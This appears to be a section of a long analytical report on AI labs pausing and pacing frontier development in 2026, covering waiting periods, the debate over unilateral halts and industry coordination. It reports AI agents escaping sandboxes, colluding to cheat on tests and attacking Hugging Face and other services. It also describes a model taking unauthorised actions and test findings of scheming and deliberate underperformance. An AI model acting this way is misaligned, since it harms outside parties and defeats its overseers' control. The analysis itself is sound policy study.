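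Evaluators can still make concealment easier to notice. METR can disclose that Anthropic removed important evidence, and Transluce can report that OpenAI refused a request. If either company began to break a promise, the first public sign might be such a refusal or the early end of a pilot. Rivals would then have to decide whether to keep holding back, without knowing whether the company was racing or only protecting its secrets.

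## Training delays and waiting periods in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted training in the summer of 2026, after their AI agents had acted against other people's systems. Anthropic delayed training again in November, this time without an accident to prompt it.

### OpenAI's two pauses

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. The agents broke out of their sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to contain them, and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reported that the immediate damage was limited, but that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose agents were responsible. About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes had used a message board to help each other cheat on the test, and about 700 of them joined the attack to get the answers, according to *The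 report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026). OpenAI had missed several chances to notice, the first in late May. The company later disclosed that its models had also broken into four other services.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes what the company stopped:

- Straight after the attack, it stopped running frontier models on research computers where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then cleared the remaining work case by case.
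- It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.
- It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold beyond the two weeks, while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

OpenAI continued working on products and some other research during the pause. But it had never before paused any development for safety reasons, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026).

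OpenAI had another reason besides the attack. On 7 August, it concluded that an unreleased model called Astra, which it says had no part in the attack, might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. Forlini reports that the framework committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level. The company delayed Astra's wider release, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026), and on 18 August much of the work on the model was still on hold until more secure systems were ready.

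OpenAI showed that a company can keep, at least partly and for a few weeks, the kind of promise Anthropic dropped in February. But OpenAI had already stopped some work before it assessed Astra, so it is hard to tell how much the written policy contributed.

Despite OpenAI's repairs, its agents escaped from a sandbox again on the weekend of 19–20 September, and the company paused training a second time, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*. An internal research model had briefly used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The second pause lasted less than two weeks. OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, according to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI：在加强安全措施且断开互联网连接的情况下，恢复了前沿AI训练*. It announced the restart only on 23 October, saying it had barred internet access during frontier training, according to KSL's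 *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, had reported finding several new holes in OpenAI's internal systems.

OpenAI wrote in August that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Experts estimated the computing cost of investigating the attack at $4 million to $15 million, according to Forlini. The monitoring may matter more over time because it adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. OpenAI lost the fortnight only once, but it pays for monitoring on every run, unlike a rival that monitors less.

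OpenAI would probably have paused whatever its rivals did. A company whose agents break into other businesses risks lawsuits, new regulation and further damage to its own systems. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, the danger had become high enough that slowing down served the company's own interest. The pauses are therefore good evidence that a leading developer can stop a training run and restart it later, but weaker evidence that it would do so for the sake of others.

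### Anthropic's first pause

At the start of September, Anthropic disclosed that it too had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, traced the decision to two incidents reported in late July. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by Britain's AI Security Institute. Anthropic then built a system that automatically blocks attempts to escape a test environment, and cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters. It had moved about 150 product engineers to security work since April.

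Some people in the industry credited the July petition for both companies' pauses. Since each company had its own incident, the petition may have affected how they described the pauses more than whether they paused. OpenAI called its decision "pacing model development", using the petition's language. The pauses look like parallel restraint with a common cause. They probably overlapped, which would have reduced what each company lost to the other, but neither could count on that in advance.

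Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions". A company can't plan around a rival's pause if it learns of it only after the rival has resumed training.

### OpenAI's postponed listing

In September, Altman postponed OpenAI's public listing, saying that safety work was easier in a private company. Curry (2026) noted in *OpenAI’s 2026 IPO Delay* that this might leave more room for Anthropic's listing. Anthropic went public in November with a record-breaking debut.

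Anthropic had been preparing to sell shares since at least June, so it did not set out to exploit OpenAI's decision. But it didn't match that decision, and OpenAI went without the money a listing would have raised. Altman's reason is plausible, since shareholders who can sell at any moment may punish a company for delaying training. The first test came eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, when the company announced another training delay.

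### What Anthropic announced on 30 November

In his second essay on pacing, Amodei described several steps that Anthropic had taken voluntarily and alone. The largest was moving the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Anthropic said it would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its safety and security by January.

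On a trial basis, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research meant to make later models more capable. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Anthropic had also delayed full internal use of one frontier model and recently paused the general release of new ones. It had put Claude Fable 5.2 on sale only three weeks earlier, so its customers had not yet gone long without a new model.

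Amodei said that no incident, or credible suspicion of one, prompted the pretraining delay, and the policy Anthropic rewrote in February did not automatically require a pause. The delay is therefore better evidence of willingness to sacrifice than the summer pauses. But Anthropic had other reasons to look careful. METR had just estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and Congress was considering new restrictions.

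Anthropic wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably the model behaves as its developers intend. It moved more staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were, since one flaw that exposes the weights could matter more than thousands of outdated software packages. Anthropic could also have fixed many of the issues without delaying a model, by hiring more people or moving staff from other projects. But engineers who are preparing a training run can't spend the same weeks on security. Amodei had argued in September that a slowdown is useful only if developers do more safety work in the meantime, which Anthropic says it did.

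### How a waiting period works

Developers have used AI to improve AI for years, for example to make calculations on chips more efficient or to write code that filters training data. Amodei considers such uses unremarkable. He thinks models may soon be capable of the opposite extreme, recursive self-improvement without any human intervention or understanding, and that no company should allow it. He uses a waiting period to separate the two. It limits how soon a new model can help build the next one, but still allows the use of AI in research.

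Suppose the next model takes 180 days of research with today's model, and a newly finished model would double the speed of that research. A company that uses the new model immediately needs only 90 days. If it has to wait, it works at the old speed until the wait ends, then does the rest at double speed.

| Waiting period | Research at the old speed | Research at double speed | Total | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
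| None | 0 days | 90 days | 90 days | 0 |
| 14 days | 14 days | 83 days | 97 days | 7 days |
| 60 days | 60 days | 60 days | 120 days | 30 days |
| 90 days | 90 days | 45 days | 135 days | 45 days |

If the new model multiplies the speed of research by *s*, a wait of *w* days delays its successor by *w*(1 − 1/*s*) days, as long as the research would outlast the wait. A 14-day wait therefore delays the successor by little more than a day if the model speeds up research by 10%, and by nearly 13 days if it speeds up research tenfold. The rule has the most effect when AI is doing most of the research, which is when Amodei thinks a limit is most necessary.

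A waiting period would also cap the speed of recursive self-improvement. Even if models could build their successors in a single day, a 14-day wait would limit a chain of models, each helping to build the next, to about 26 a year. A 90-day wait would limit it to about four. People would have at least the full waiting period to study each model before it influenced another.

An evaluator inside the company could check the rule more easily than a general promise to go slower, because they would only need to find out whether anyone used a particular model for a particular purpose before a particular date. But people would have to agree on what counts as capability research and which models are new enough to be covered. A tool that finds errors in training code, for instance, may make a model both safer and more capable. And if the rule covers only large advances, a company could release many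 small improvements to its own researchers without ever triggering the waiting period.

### Why 14 days alone and 60 to 90 by law

Amodei wants a federal law with five main elements: risk assessments, mandatory testing by government agencies or outside organisations, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and limits on the pace of frontier development. For the speed limit, he suggests an initial waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could lengthen substantially. Anthropic's own waiting period is about a sixth to a quarter as long.

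One simple explanation is competition. In the example above, a company that alone observed a 90-day wait would fall 45 days further behind an equally fast rival with each new model, so a three-month lead would disappear after two models. With a 14-day wait, the lead would last for about a dozen models. If a law imposed the 90-day wait on all American companies, they would each lose the same 45 days per model and keep their relative positions, though developers in other countries could still gain on them.

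Amodei also called the 14-day wait an experiment and said Anthropic might extend it. Even a company without competitors might start with a short wait, to find out what the rule disrupts before adopting a stricter one. If Anthropic is mainly learning, it should lengthen the wait within a few model generations whether or not Congress acts, but if competition is the obstacle, the wait will probably stay near 14 days until a law covers its rivals.

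Anthropic could close some of the gap by promising to wait 60 days once OpenAI and Google did the same, and evaluators at each company could confirm it. The subscribers who sued over the September statements would probably call such an offer an invitation to restrict output, so Anthropic is legally safer adopting a short wait alone.

### How much delay the measures would cause

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated how each step would affect the pace of progress. Lifland (2026) gave results for two milestones in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. The first is an AI that matches the best human AI researchers and can fully automate AI research, and the second is AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work.

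| Measure | Main assumption | Median delay to automated AI research | Median delay to automated white-collar work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | Kept up throughout takeoff, when AI rapidly speeds up its own development | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

Lifland estimated that the six-week pretraining delay would postpone the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. A one-off delay of 42 days would thus achieve much less than a 14-day rule that applies repeatedly. Lifland's estimate assumes that Anthropic's other research continues, so the company can spend the six weeks using its existing models to improve its methods. The run that starts in January should then be better than the one it would have started in November.

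These figures are medians from wide ranges of possible outcomes, and Lifland thinks the pretraining figure is slightly too low. The assumption that a 60- to 90-day wait would apply to every small improvement is generous, because Amodei proposed it only for models with "significantly greater capabilities". If Anthropic waits and another company does not, the milestones are delayed only until the other company would reach them.

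The AI Futures Project wants a much longer slowdown, so an estimate that makes Anthropic's delay look small fits its argument. But the same modelling supports another Anthropic step, the 14-day wait. Lifland called its effect "non-negligible" and thought it would also be good practice for longer waits. OpenAI's staff had defended holding back GPT-2 on similar grounds.

### Is six weeks a long time?

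Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because the leading American developers are seldom more than a few months apart. Earlier in the year, OpenAI had reported a model competitive with Mythos Preview on one security test eleven weeks after Anthropic announced it. A six-week delay is more than half that time, and a company that reached the market that much later could lose customers to a rival that was ahead in the meantime.

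Amodei's statement is consistent with Lifland's estimate, because Amodei was describing Anthropic's position in the race and Lifland was estimating when dangerous capabilities will arrive. A delay can threaten a company's lead while making little difference to the public's safety. Amodei's figure is also closer to an upper limit on the lost time, because Anthropic can shorten later stages of training and keep improving its existing models. If METR is right that Anthropic is now progressing twice as fast as before, a six-week delay means more lost progress than it used to, but the company can also catch up faster.

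Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the news, to $98.85, according to The Straits Times. This is weak evidence that investors did not expect the delay to be very expensive, since the shares should have fallen if they had. However, the shares were already moving sharply. They had dipped below their offer price of $83 the week before, and the 8% rise implies that they had recovered to about $91.50, a gain of more than 10%, before the essay appeared. The further rise could therefore have been unrelated to the essay. A comparison with other AI companies' shares that morning would be more informative.

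Investors may also have welcomed the delay. Fixing security flaws reduces the chance of an accident like OpenAI's, and a company that looks responsible may face milder regulation. If so, the delay could have been both sincere and good for business. The rise in the share price would then encourage other companies considering a delay, but the delay would be weaker evidence that Anthropic is willing to lose money for safety.

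### The response from OpenAI and others

OpenAI replied within hours. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed "evolving limits" on how much smarter than people AI becomes. They also proposed requiring developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each new capability threshold.

Frontier safety policies already apply the second principle to single companies, and the proposal would extend it to the whole industry. The first principle would be new, but it needs a numerical limit and a way to measure intelligence. OpenAI suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a commentary on the essay, argues that the proposal amounts to having no limits. That criticism is fair for a limit that can move whenever models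 improve, but it is too dismissive of the second principle, which could stop a developer if someone else judged the safeguards.

Neither principle includes a waiting period or a delay to a particular model. According to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026), OpenAI could point to its own pause in September, and both companies acknowledged that slowing down put them at a competitive disadvantage. But OpenAI paused two months before Anthropic's announcement, to deal with a security failure, so it was not matching Anthropic. By 5 December, there were no reports that OpenAI, Google, Meta or SpaceXAI had adopted a waiting period, though five days is too short to conclude that they won't.

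Amodei hopes that the race to the top will lead Anthropic's rivals to follow its example. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into a race towards superintelligence as well as one towards better safety practices. He thinks this is a bad trade if even the best practices are inadequate. On Lifland's figures, Anthropic's six-week delay would offset its influence on the race towards superintelligence only if that influence had brought dangerous capabilities forward by at most two or three days.

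## Whether one company should stop on its own

If a six-week delay makes so little difference, a company that fears a catastrophe could stop frontier work altogether and tell the world why. The writer Scott Alexander named this idea SURA, short for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", in *Against SURA*, an autumn 2026 essay opposing it. Alexander supports a worldwide pause, but he objects to the view that companies worried about AI should stop even if the race continues without them, that their worried employees should resign even from safety jobs, and that worried countries should ban or heavily restrict AI progress alone. He thinks the people who hold this view have "no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*).

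### Alexander's premises

Alexander divides strategies into Plan A, working for a global pause, and Plan C, which covers everything else. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026), the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin describes how Plan C would go. The careful companies widen their lead over the careless ones. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, the careful companies pause together and put all their effort into making one AI safe. They release it just before the others catch up.

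A global pause needs an informed public, educated politicians and technology to verify that everyone has stopped, whereas Plan C needs leading companies whose staff care about alignment. But under SURA, those companies should stop and those staff should leave. The table gives Alexander's premises as Mowshowitz summarises them, with Mowshowitz's replies.

| Alexander's premise | Mowshowitz's reply |
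|---|---|
| Many actions that make a global pause more likely reduce the chance of surviving without one | True in general, but often false of the particular actions in dispute, which help both plans |
| A global pause is the best outcome but probably won't happen, so many of the good outcomes come from Plan C | True, and Alexander's strongest point |
| The right strategy is to support a pause while preparing for Plan C | True for the world as a whole, but not necessarily for each person or group |
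| Telling careful companies to stop ruins Plan C | Extreme versions might, but reasonable ones probably help even Plan C |
| SURA makes sense only if some of these hold: alignment is nearly hopeless in a race, racing is wrong in itself, racing uses up valuable time, and resignations help win a pause | These are key arguments, but SURA could be right even if all four were false |
| SURA makes even a global pause less likely | Resigning from a major lab while raising the alarm "obviously works" |
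| The communities most worried about AI already agree on SURA | They have no consensus on working only for a global pause |

Much of this disagreement is about how many people would resign. If one in fifty of a company's safety researchers resigned in public, Plan C would lose little and the public might learn a lot, but if all of them did, Plan C would lose nearly everything. Alexander is mostly judging what would happen if everyone followed the advice, while Mowshowitz is mostly judging what would happen if a few more people did.

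Plan C also depends on coordination, because the careful companies have to pause together when winning is worth most. Fudenberg and Koh's model gives some reason to hope they would, since firms in it slow down out of self-interest once the danger is high enough. But if the careful companies led their rivals by about the eleven weeks that OpenAI took to match Mythos Preview on one security test, they could pause for no longer than that before rivals caught up, far short of the extra year or two of research that Amodei wants.

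### Helping the better side

Buterin, who claims only medium confidence, thinks Plan C has the same logic as openly nationalistic calls for America to race ahead. In both, people who believe they are the good guys try to build a dangerous technology before the bad guys do. He criticizes the plan using a distinction Alexander himself once drew between asymmetric weapons, such as logical debate, which work better for people who are right, and symmetric ones, such as violence, which work equally well for anyone. Building the most powerful AI first is a symmetric weapon. If every company that considers itself more careful than its rivals races for that reason, nearly every company will race.

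Buterin also thinks Plan C could make the safety-focused labs distrust one another, according to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026). That would make their final joint pause harder to arrange, since each lab would have to trust whichever company ended up with the one safe AI.

In a reply to Buterin, Alexander accepted that the careful companies might fail to agree on a pause, but argued that the better side should not then surrender. He wrote that he hates war but would not ask Ukraine to stop fighting or good people to desert its army. He would like every country to give up nuclear weapons, but would not want one to disarm while its enemies kept theirs.

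*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes this passage and offers different comparisons. In one, some Mexican drug cartels are arming themselves to overthrow the government, and a group of citizens arms itself to do so first, promising to arrest the cartels and restore democracy afterwards. Pace asks whether the government should reward the citizens or arrest them too.

The comparisons differ in whether the better side adds to the danger. A Ukrainian soldier doesn't make a Russian victory more likely, but a careful AI company may make a catastrophe more likely, because its discoveries spread and its success pushes rivals to hurry. Of Alexander's examples, nuclear weapons are the closest to AI, since every arsenal adds some risk. But an arsenal can also deter an attack, and it isn't clear that one company's stronger model deters another company from building its own. Pace's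 comparisons are too harsh if careful companies mostly replace careless ones, and fair if they mostly speed everyone up.

### A duty that ignores rivals

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström argues in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) that anyone on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay or avoid doing so, "and do so unconditionally". He therefore objects to Amodei's unwillingness to adopt a 60- to 90-day waiting period unless competitors do the same.

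Häggström calculates that if six more generations of Claude lead to an AI that nobody can stop, and no progress happens during Anthropic's 14-day waits, the waits would give the world 6 × 14 = 84 extra days. He considers both assumptions generous. If each new model doubled the speed of research and work continued at the old speed during each wait, as in the earlier example, the gain would be only 42 days.

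Amodei could accept Häggström's principle and deny that it applies. Amodei believes that companies can build AI safely, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Häggström thinks Amodei's plan will probably end in disaster. They therefore disagree mostly about the size of the risk.

The principle can also mean two things. It may be a duty to make a catastrophe later or less likely. What rivals do would then still matter, because a halt that handed the lead to a reckless company could delay the catastrophe by a month but make it more probable. Or it may be a duty not to cause the catastrophe oneself, in which case a company should stop whatever its rivals do, even when stopping makes nobody safer. Mowshowitz does not generally judge acts by rules of this second kind, but agrees that building something that might kill everyone seems to break them.

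A company known to follow such a duty would be completely predictable. That is the best reassurance a rival could have in the assurance game, but in the prisoner's dilemma it would let the rival race without fear of retaliation.

### A halt that can end

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, argues that Alexander attacked a weak version of the proposal. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a stronger version, in which a leading company stops its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capabilities experiments too. The company moves the staff to alignment and products instead of laying them off, and resumes if no other company follows. It defines the pause in terms of its own teams and projects, which is much easier than negotiating a definition that fits every company, and it can adapt the definition later as others join.

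If a company can resume after a failed halt, the halt can be worth trying at a much lower chance of success, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% if the leading company carries on and 5% if its halt leads to a general pause. If the halt is permanent and nobody follows, less careful companies take over and the risk rises to 25%. The halt then reduces the overall risk only if it has more than a 25% chance of leading to a general pause. If the company instead resumes after a few months, having lost some of its lead, a failed halt might raise the risk only to 21%, and the chance of success would need to be only above about 6%.

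A temporary halt might also persuade rivals better than a permanent one. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each developer holds back because the other will race if it doesn't. A company can make that threat if it will resume in three months, but not if it has stopped for good.

Companies could instead promise to pause only if others do, which seems to risk less. Irving disputes that such promises are easier to obtain. A company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals' behaviour and intentions, which companies seldom do. Anthropic has had difficulty telling when its 2026 promise to match careful competitors applies, which supports Irving's argument. But Irving's halt has a similar problem at the end, when the company has to decide whether any rival has also stopped. The company could reduce this problem by announcing an end date at the start and extending the halt only if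 rivals let evaluators confirm that they have stopped.

Lifland recommends a similar sequence on a larger scale: pausing AI research as soon as possible, trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown, and resuming slowly only if the negotiations fail.

An older objection is that nobody would believe a company that said it had stopped. A passage in the discussion of *AI pause will likely backfire* called a unilateral halt "not credible without assurances". Evaluators embedded in the company weaken this objection because they could confirm that training had stopped.

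### Leading by example

Amodei rejects a pause as neither feasible nor desirable. He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the technology will bring great benefits, and companies can build it safely. He instead proposes a race to the top, in which Anthropic shows that responsible practices are possible and market forces push other companies to adopt them. He says this does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. His position therefore differs slightly from Plan C, though Anthropic keeps developing AI under both.

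Amodei describes several ways for practices to spread. Other companies can use the safety techniques Anthropic publishes, and its published analyses of risk help the public oversee the industry. Customers and journalists sometimes reward good conduct. He also says that when a few recruits write to the companies they turned down and praise a responsible practice at Anthropic, the messages almost always have an effect.

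If enough engineers and customers avoided careless companies, the payoff for racing against a careful rival could fall from 4 to below 3, which would turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game.

Amodei's evidence is thin, because he names no practice, company or date. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but objects that candidates who want to seem a good cultural fit have a reason to cite whatever practice Anthropic values, so rivals may overestimate how much it matters to recruits. Counting the candidates who gave the same reason to a neutral interviewer would help show how much it matters. The practices that have spread so far, such as written safety policies and a narrower form of embedded evaluation, did not require anyone to delay a model.

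Critics also question how Anthropic uses its influence. *Mikhail Samin's Shortform* accuses the company of recruiting people by talking about safety while lobbying against regulation, as OpenAI once attracted people with its nonprofit structure. Others dispute this, and the lobbying claim fits poorly now that Amodei is asking for binding federal rules.

Amodei thinks the race to the top works best for the leading company, but he says a company that is behind keeps some of its influence. A company that halted would therefore keep some influence too, and its halt would set an example for others.

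### What the two sides disagree about

Whether a halt would help depends partly on how fast rivals would catch up. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and ten days later Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had matched it on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Rivals that close would soon overtake a company that stopped. In the assurance game, this means a company needs more confidence that its rival will follow. If the payoff for being careful alone is −1 instead of 0, the company has to be 67% sure, up from 50%. But OpenAI was this close while Anthropic was still racing, and it might move more slowly without Anthropic's pressure and ideas. In Gan's model, two labs do less capability research when the third nearly stops.

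A halt could succeed even in a prisoner's dilemma if it led governments to penalise racing. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) gives some evidence against this. It describes how a viral resignation in September led to a wave of attacks on people who warn about AI, and how these attacks persuaded several politicians and influenced the White House. Johnston sees signs that industry insiders were promoting the attacks. One accusation was that the warnings served to entrench OpenAI and Anthropic, which would be much harder to believe of a company that had just given up its lead. *Live disagreements with people around me* (Grace, 2026) argues that involving the public is less dangerous than many people in the field fear, and that regulating AI too little would be far worse than regulating it too much.

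Staff and capital might also move to less careful companies. Google lost two leading researchers after it refused to release their chatbot. Such moves would make racing against a careful rival more profitable, and could turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, adds that companies need a lead and some market power to afford expensive precautions. If the leaders paused, he argues, trailing companies would catch up and everyone would take more risks. The AI company Mechanize sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent.

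Investors might instead pull out of AI altogether. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, opposes a general pause because it would frighten investors and probably bring an "AI winter", a long period of low investment and slow progress. Grace thinks there is little risk that development would fail to restart for a very long time. If one company's halt frightened investors in the same way, it would also slow the company's rivals, which is what supporters of a halt want.

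Several observations would help to settle these questions.

| Question | Would favour a halt | Would favour carrying on |
|---|---|---|
| How fast would rivals fill the gap? | Rivals' progress slows while a leading company holds back | Rivals keep up their pace and overtake it within weeks |
| Would governments act? | Legislators cite a company's pause when they impose limits on all companies | Officials ignore the pause or punish the company |
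| How much influence would the company lose? | Rivals still copy the safety practices of companies that have fallen behind | Rivals drop a practice once the company promoting it falls behind |
| Where would staff and capital go? | Staff stay to work on safety, and investors stay or leave the field | Both move to less careful developers |

Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining until January will provide a little evidence about rivals' speed and where staff go. But the company is continuing its other research, so a full halt might have large effects even if the delay has none. A halt of several months by a leading company, with an announced end date and evaluators to confirm it, would be a much better test.

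## OpenAI and Anthropic working together directly: shared testing and withheld cryptographic findings

A company that stops alone can only hope that its rivals will follow. In a few narrow areas, rival developers have instead coordinated directly, and OpenAI and Anthropic have done so more than once.

### Testing each other's models in 2025

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*. The public could already use all six, so neither company had to show the other an unreleased model. But *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, an online summary of Anthropic's results, says the tests were run with some safeguards disabled.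 A filter that blocks dangerous requests would otherwise hide how the underlying model behaves.

The companies tested each other's models for sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong), self-preservation, whistleblowing, willingness to help with misuse, and abilities that could undermine safety tests and oversight, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*. Neither found a seriously misaligned model. In Anthropic's tests, OpenAI's o3 did better than Claude Opus 4 on most measures. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reported that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse and gave detailed instructions for making drugs.

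OpenAI found that when the developer's and the user's instructions conflicted, the Claude models were good at following the right ones. It also put models in extreme scenarios designed to tempt them to scheme. Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?* reports that the average rate of scheming was below 25%, and that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, had both the highest and the lowest rates. Some models acknowledged in their reasoning that they were scheming. Others deliberately did badly on a task to avoid a penalty.

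Each company had a reason to make its rival look bad, so Anthropic's finding that o3 was better aligned than its own model is more credible than a finding in its own favour. OpenAI took only a small risk by letting a competitor publish embarrassing results, because the tested models had powered ChatGPT before GPT-5, which OpenAI had released by the time the results came out in late August.

The tests also could not have settled whether a model was safe enough to release. eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI* quotes OpenAI as saying that the tests measured "model propensities", the kinds of bad behaviour a model might show, and were not full threat assessments. Anthropic called the science "new and far from mature". Two rivals can easily accept immature tests if nothing depends on the results, but they would argue about every scenario if a failed test obliged one of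 them to delay a product.

By early December 2026, there was no public report of a second round. The companies may have less need for one now that METR works inside both, because METR doesn't compete with either and can see more than their public models.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum, founded in July 2023, is a non-profit through which large American developers cooperate on safety and security. Its executive director told a congressional subcommittee in June that it had six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole, 2026). SpaceXAI and the Chinese developers are not members.

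In March 2025, all the members signed an agreement to share information voluntarily. According to Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, it covers three subjects:

- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks or ways to corrupt a model's training data
- threats, meaning attempts to break into a model or manipulate it, and who is behind them
- capabilities of concern, such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks or acting autonomously

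The Frontier Model Forum had spent about a year working out the agreement's scope with its members' experts and lawyers, according to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Its *Progress Update* later reported that members had shared all three kinds of information, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also began using the Forum to share ways of detecting Chinese developers who train models on the outputs of American models, according to *Frontier Model Forum*, a business article that cites Bloomberg.

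Cooperation of that last kind requires little sacrifice, because all three companies lose sales if competitors can copy their models cheaply. Sharing jailbreaks is slightly more generous, since it helps a rival protect its product, but a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on another's, and an attack on either hurts the industry's reputation.

The third subject is the most relevant to a slowdown. The coordinated pausing scheme described earlier needs a warning whenever a developer's model fails a test. The Forum's agreement could provide that warning, but there is no sign that it obliges anyone to pause. A company that gives a warning also reveals to its competitors what its unreleased models can do, so it has a commercial reason to say little or delay it.

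Outsiders can't judge how well the agreement works. A commenter on *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* pointed out that the agreement's full text is not public, so it is unclear whether or how the members enforce it. The commenter thought that private channels could still be useful, because a company's lawyers might let it show rivals research that they would not let it publish. In May 2026, Frontier Model Forum (2026) was still calling for clearer frameworks and protections to encourage sharing, which suggests that companies were holding back more than the Forum would like.

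In June, Amazon complained about a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The agreement covers this kind of vulnerability, and both companies are Forum members. But Amazon took its finding to the administration, which then forced the model off the market. It is not publicly known whether Amazon also used the Forum. Even if it did, the agreement didn't keep the dispute between the two companies.

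### Weaknesses in encryption

Anthropic has published some of its discoveries about cryptography in full. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published on 28 July 2026, described two attacks that the company's researchers had found with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and the other worked on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing them gave criminals nothing to exploit.

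Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in a joint statement on 5 December that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both companies told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They did not name the affected algorithms, explain their methods or give the exact dates of the discoveries.

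The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself, so fixing them means replacing the algorithms. Post-quantum cryptography already offers replacements, which use different mathematics and are meant to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to switch their own systems several years from now, but moved the date to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier. They also restricted access to the findings and strengthened the safeguards that stop their models from helping people develop such attacks.

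The government had already issued its own warning on 2 December. The White House cyber office (ONCD) and two security agencies, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, said in their *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances* that the discoveries did not pose an "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA nevertheless urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to switch faster, Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds*. Eight companies, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Apple, endorsed a faster transition the same day, according to Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*.

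VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Naming an algorithm would have shown attackers where to look. Anthropic and OpenAI did not disclose whether they had found the same weaknesses. If they had, each company's secrecy was useful only as long as the other also kept quiet, much as a single publication was enough to end the delay over GPT-2.

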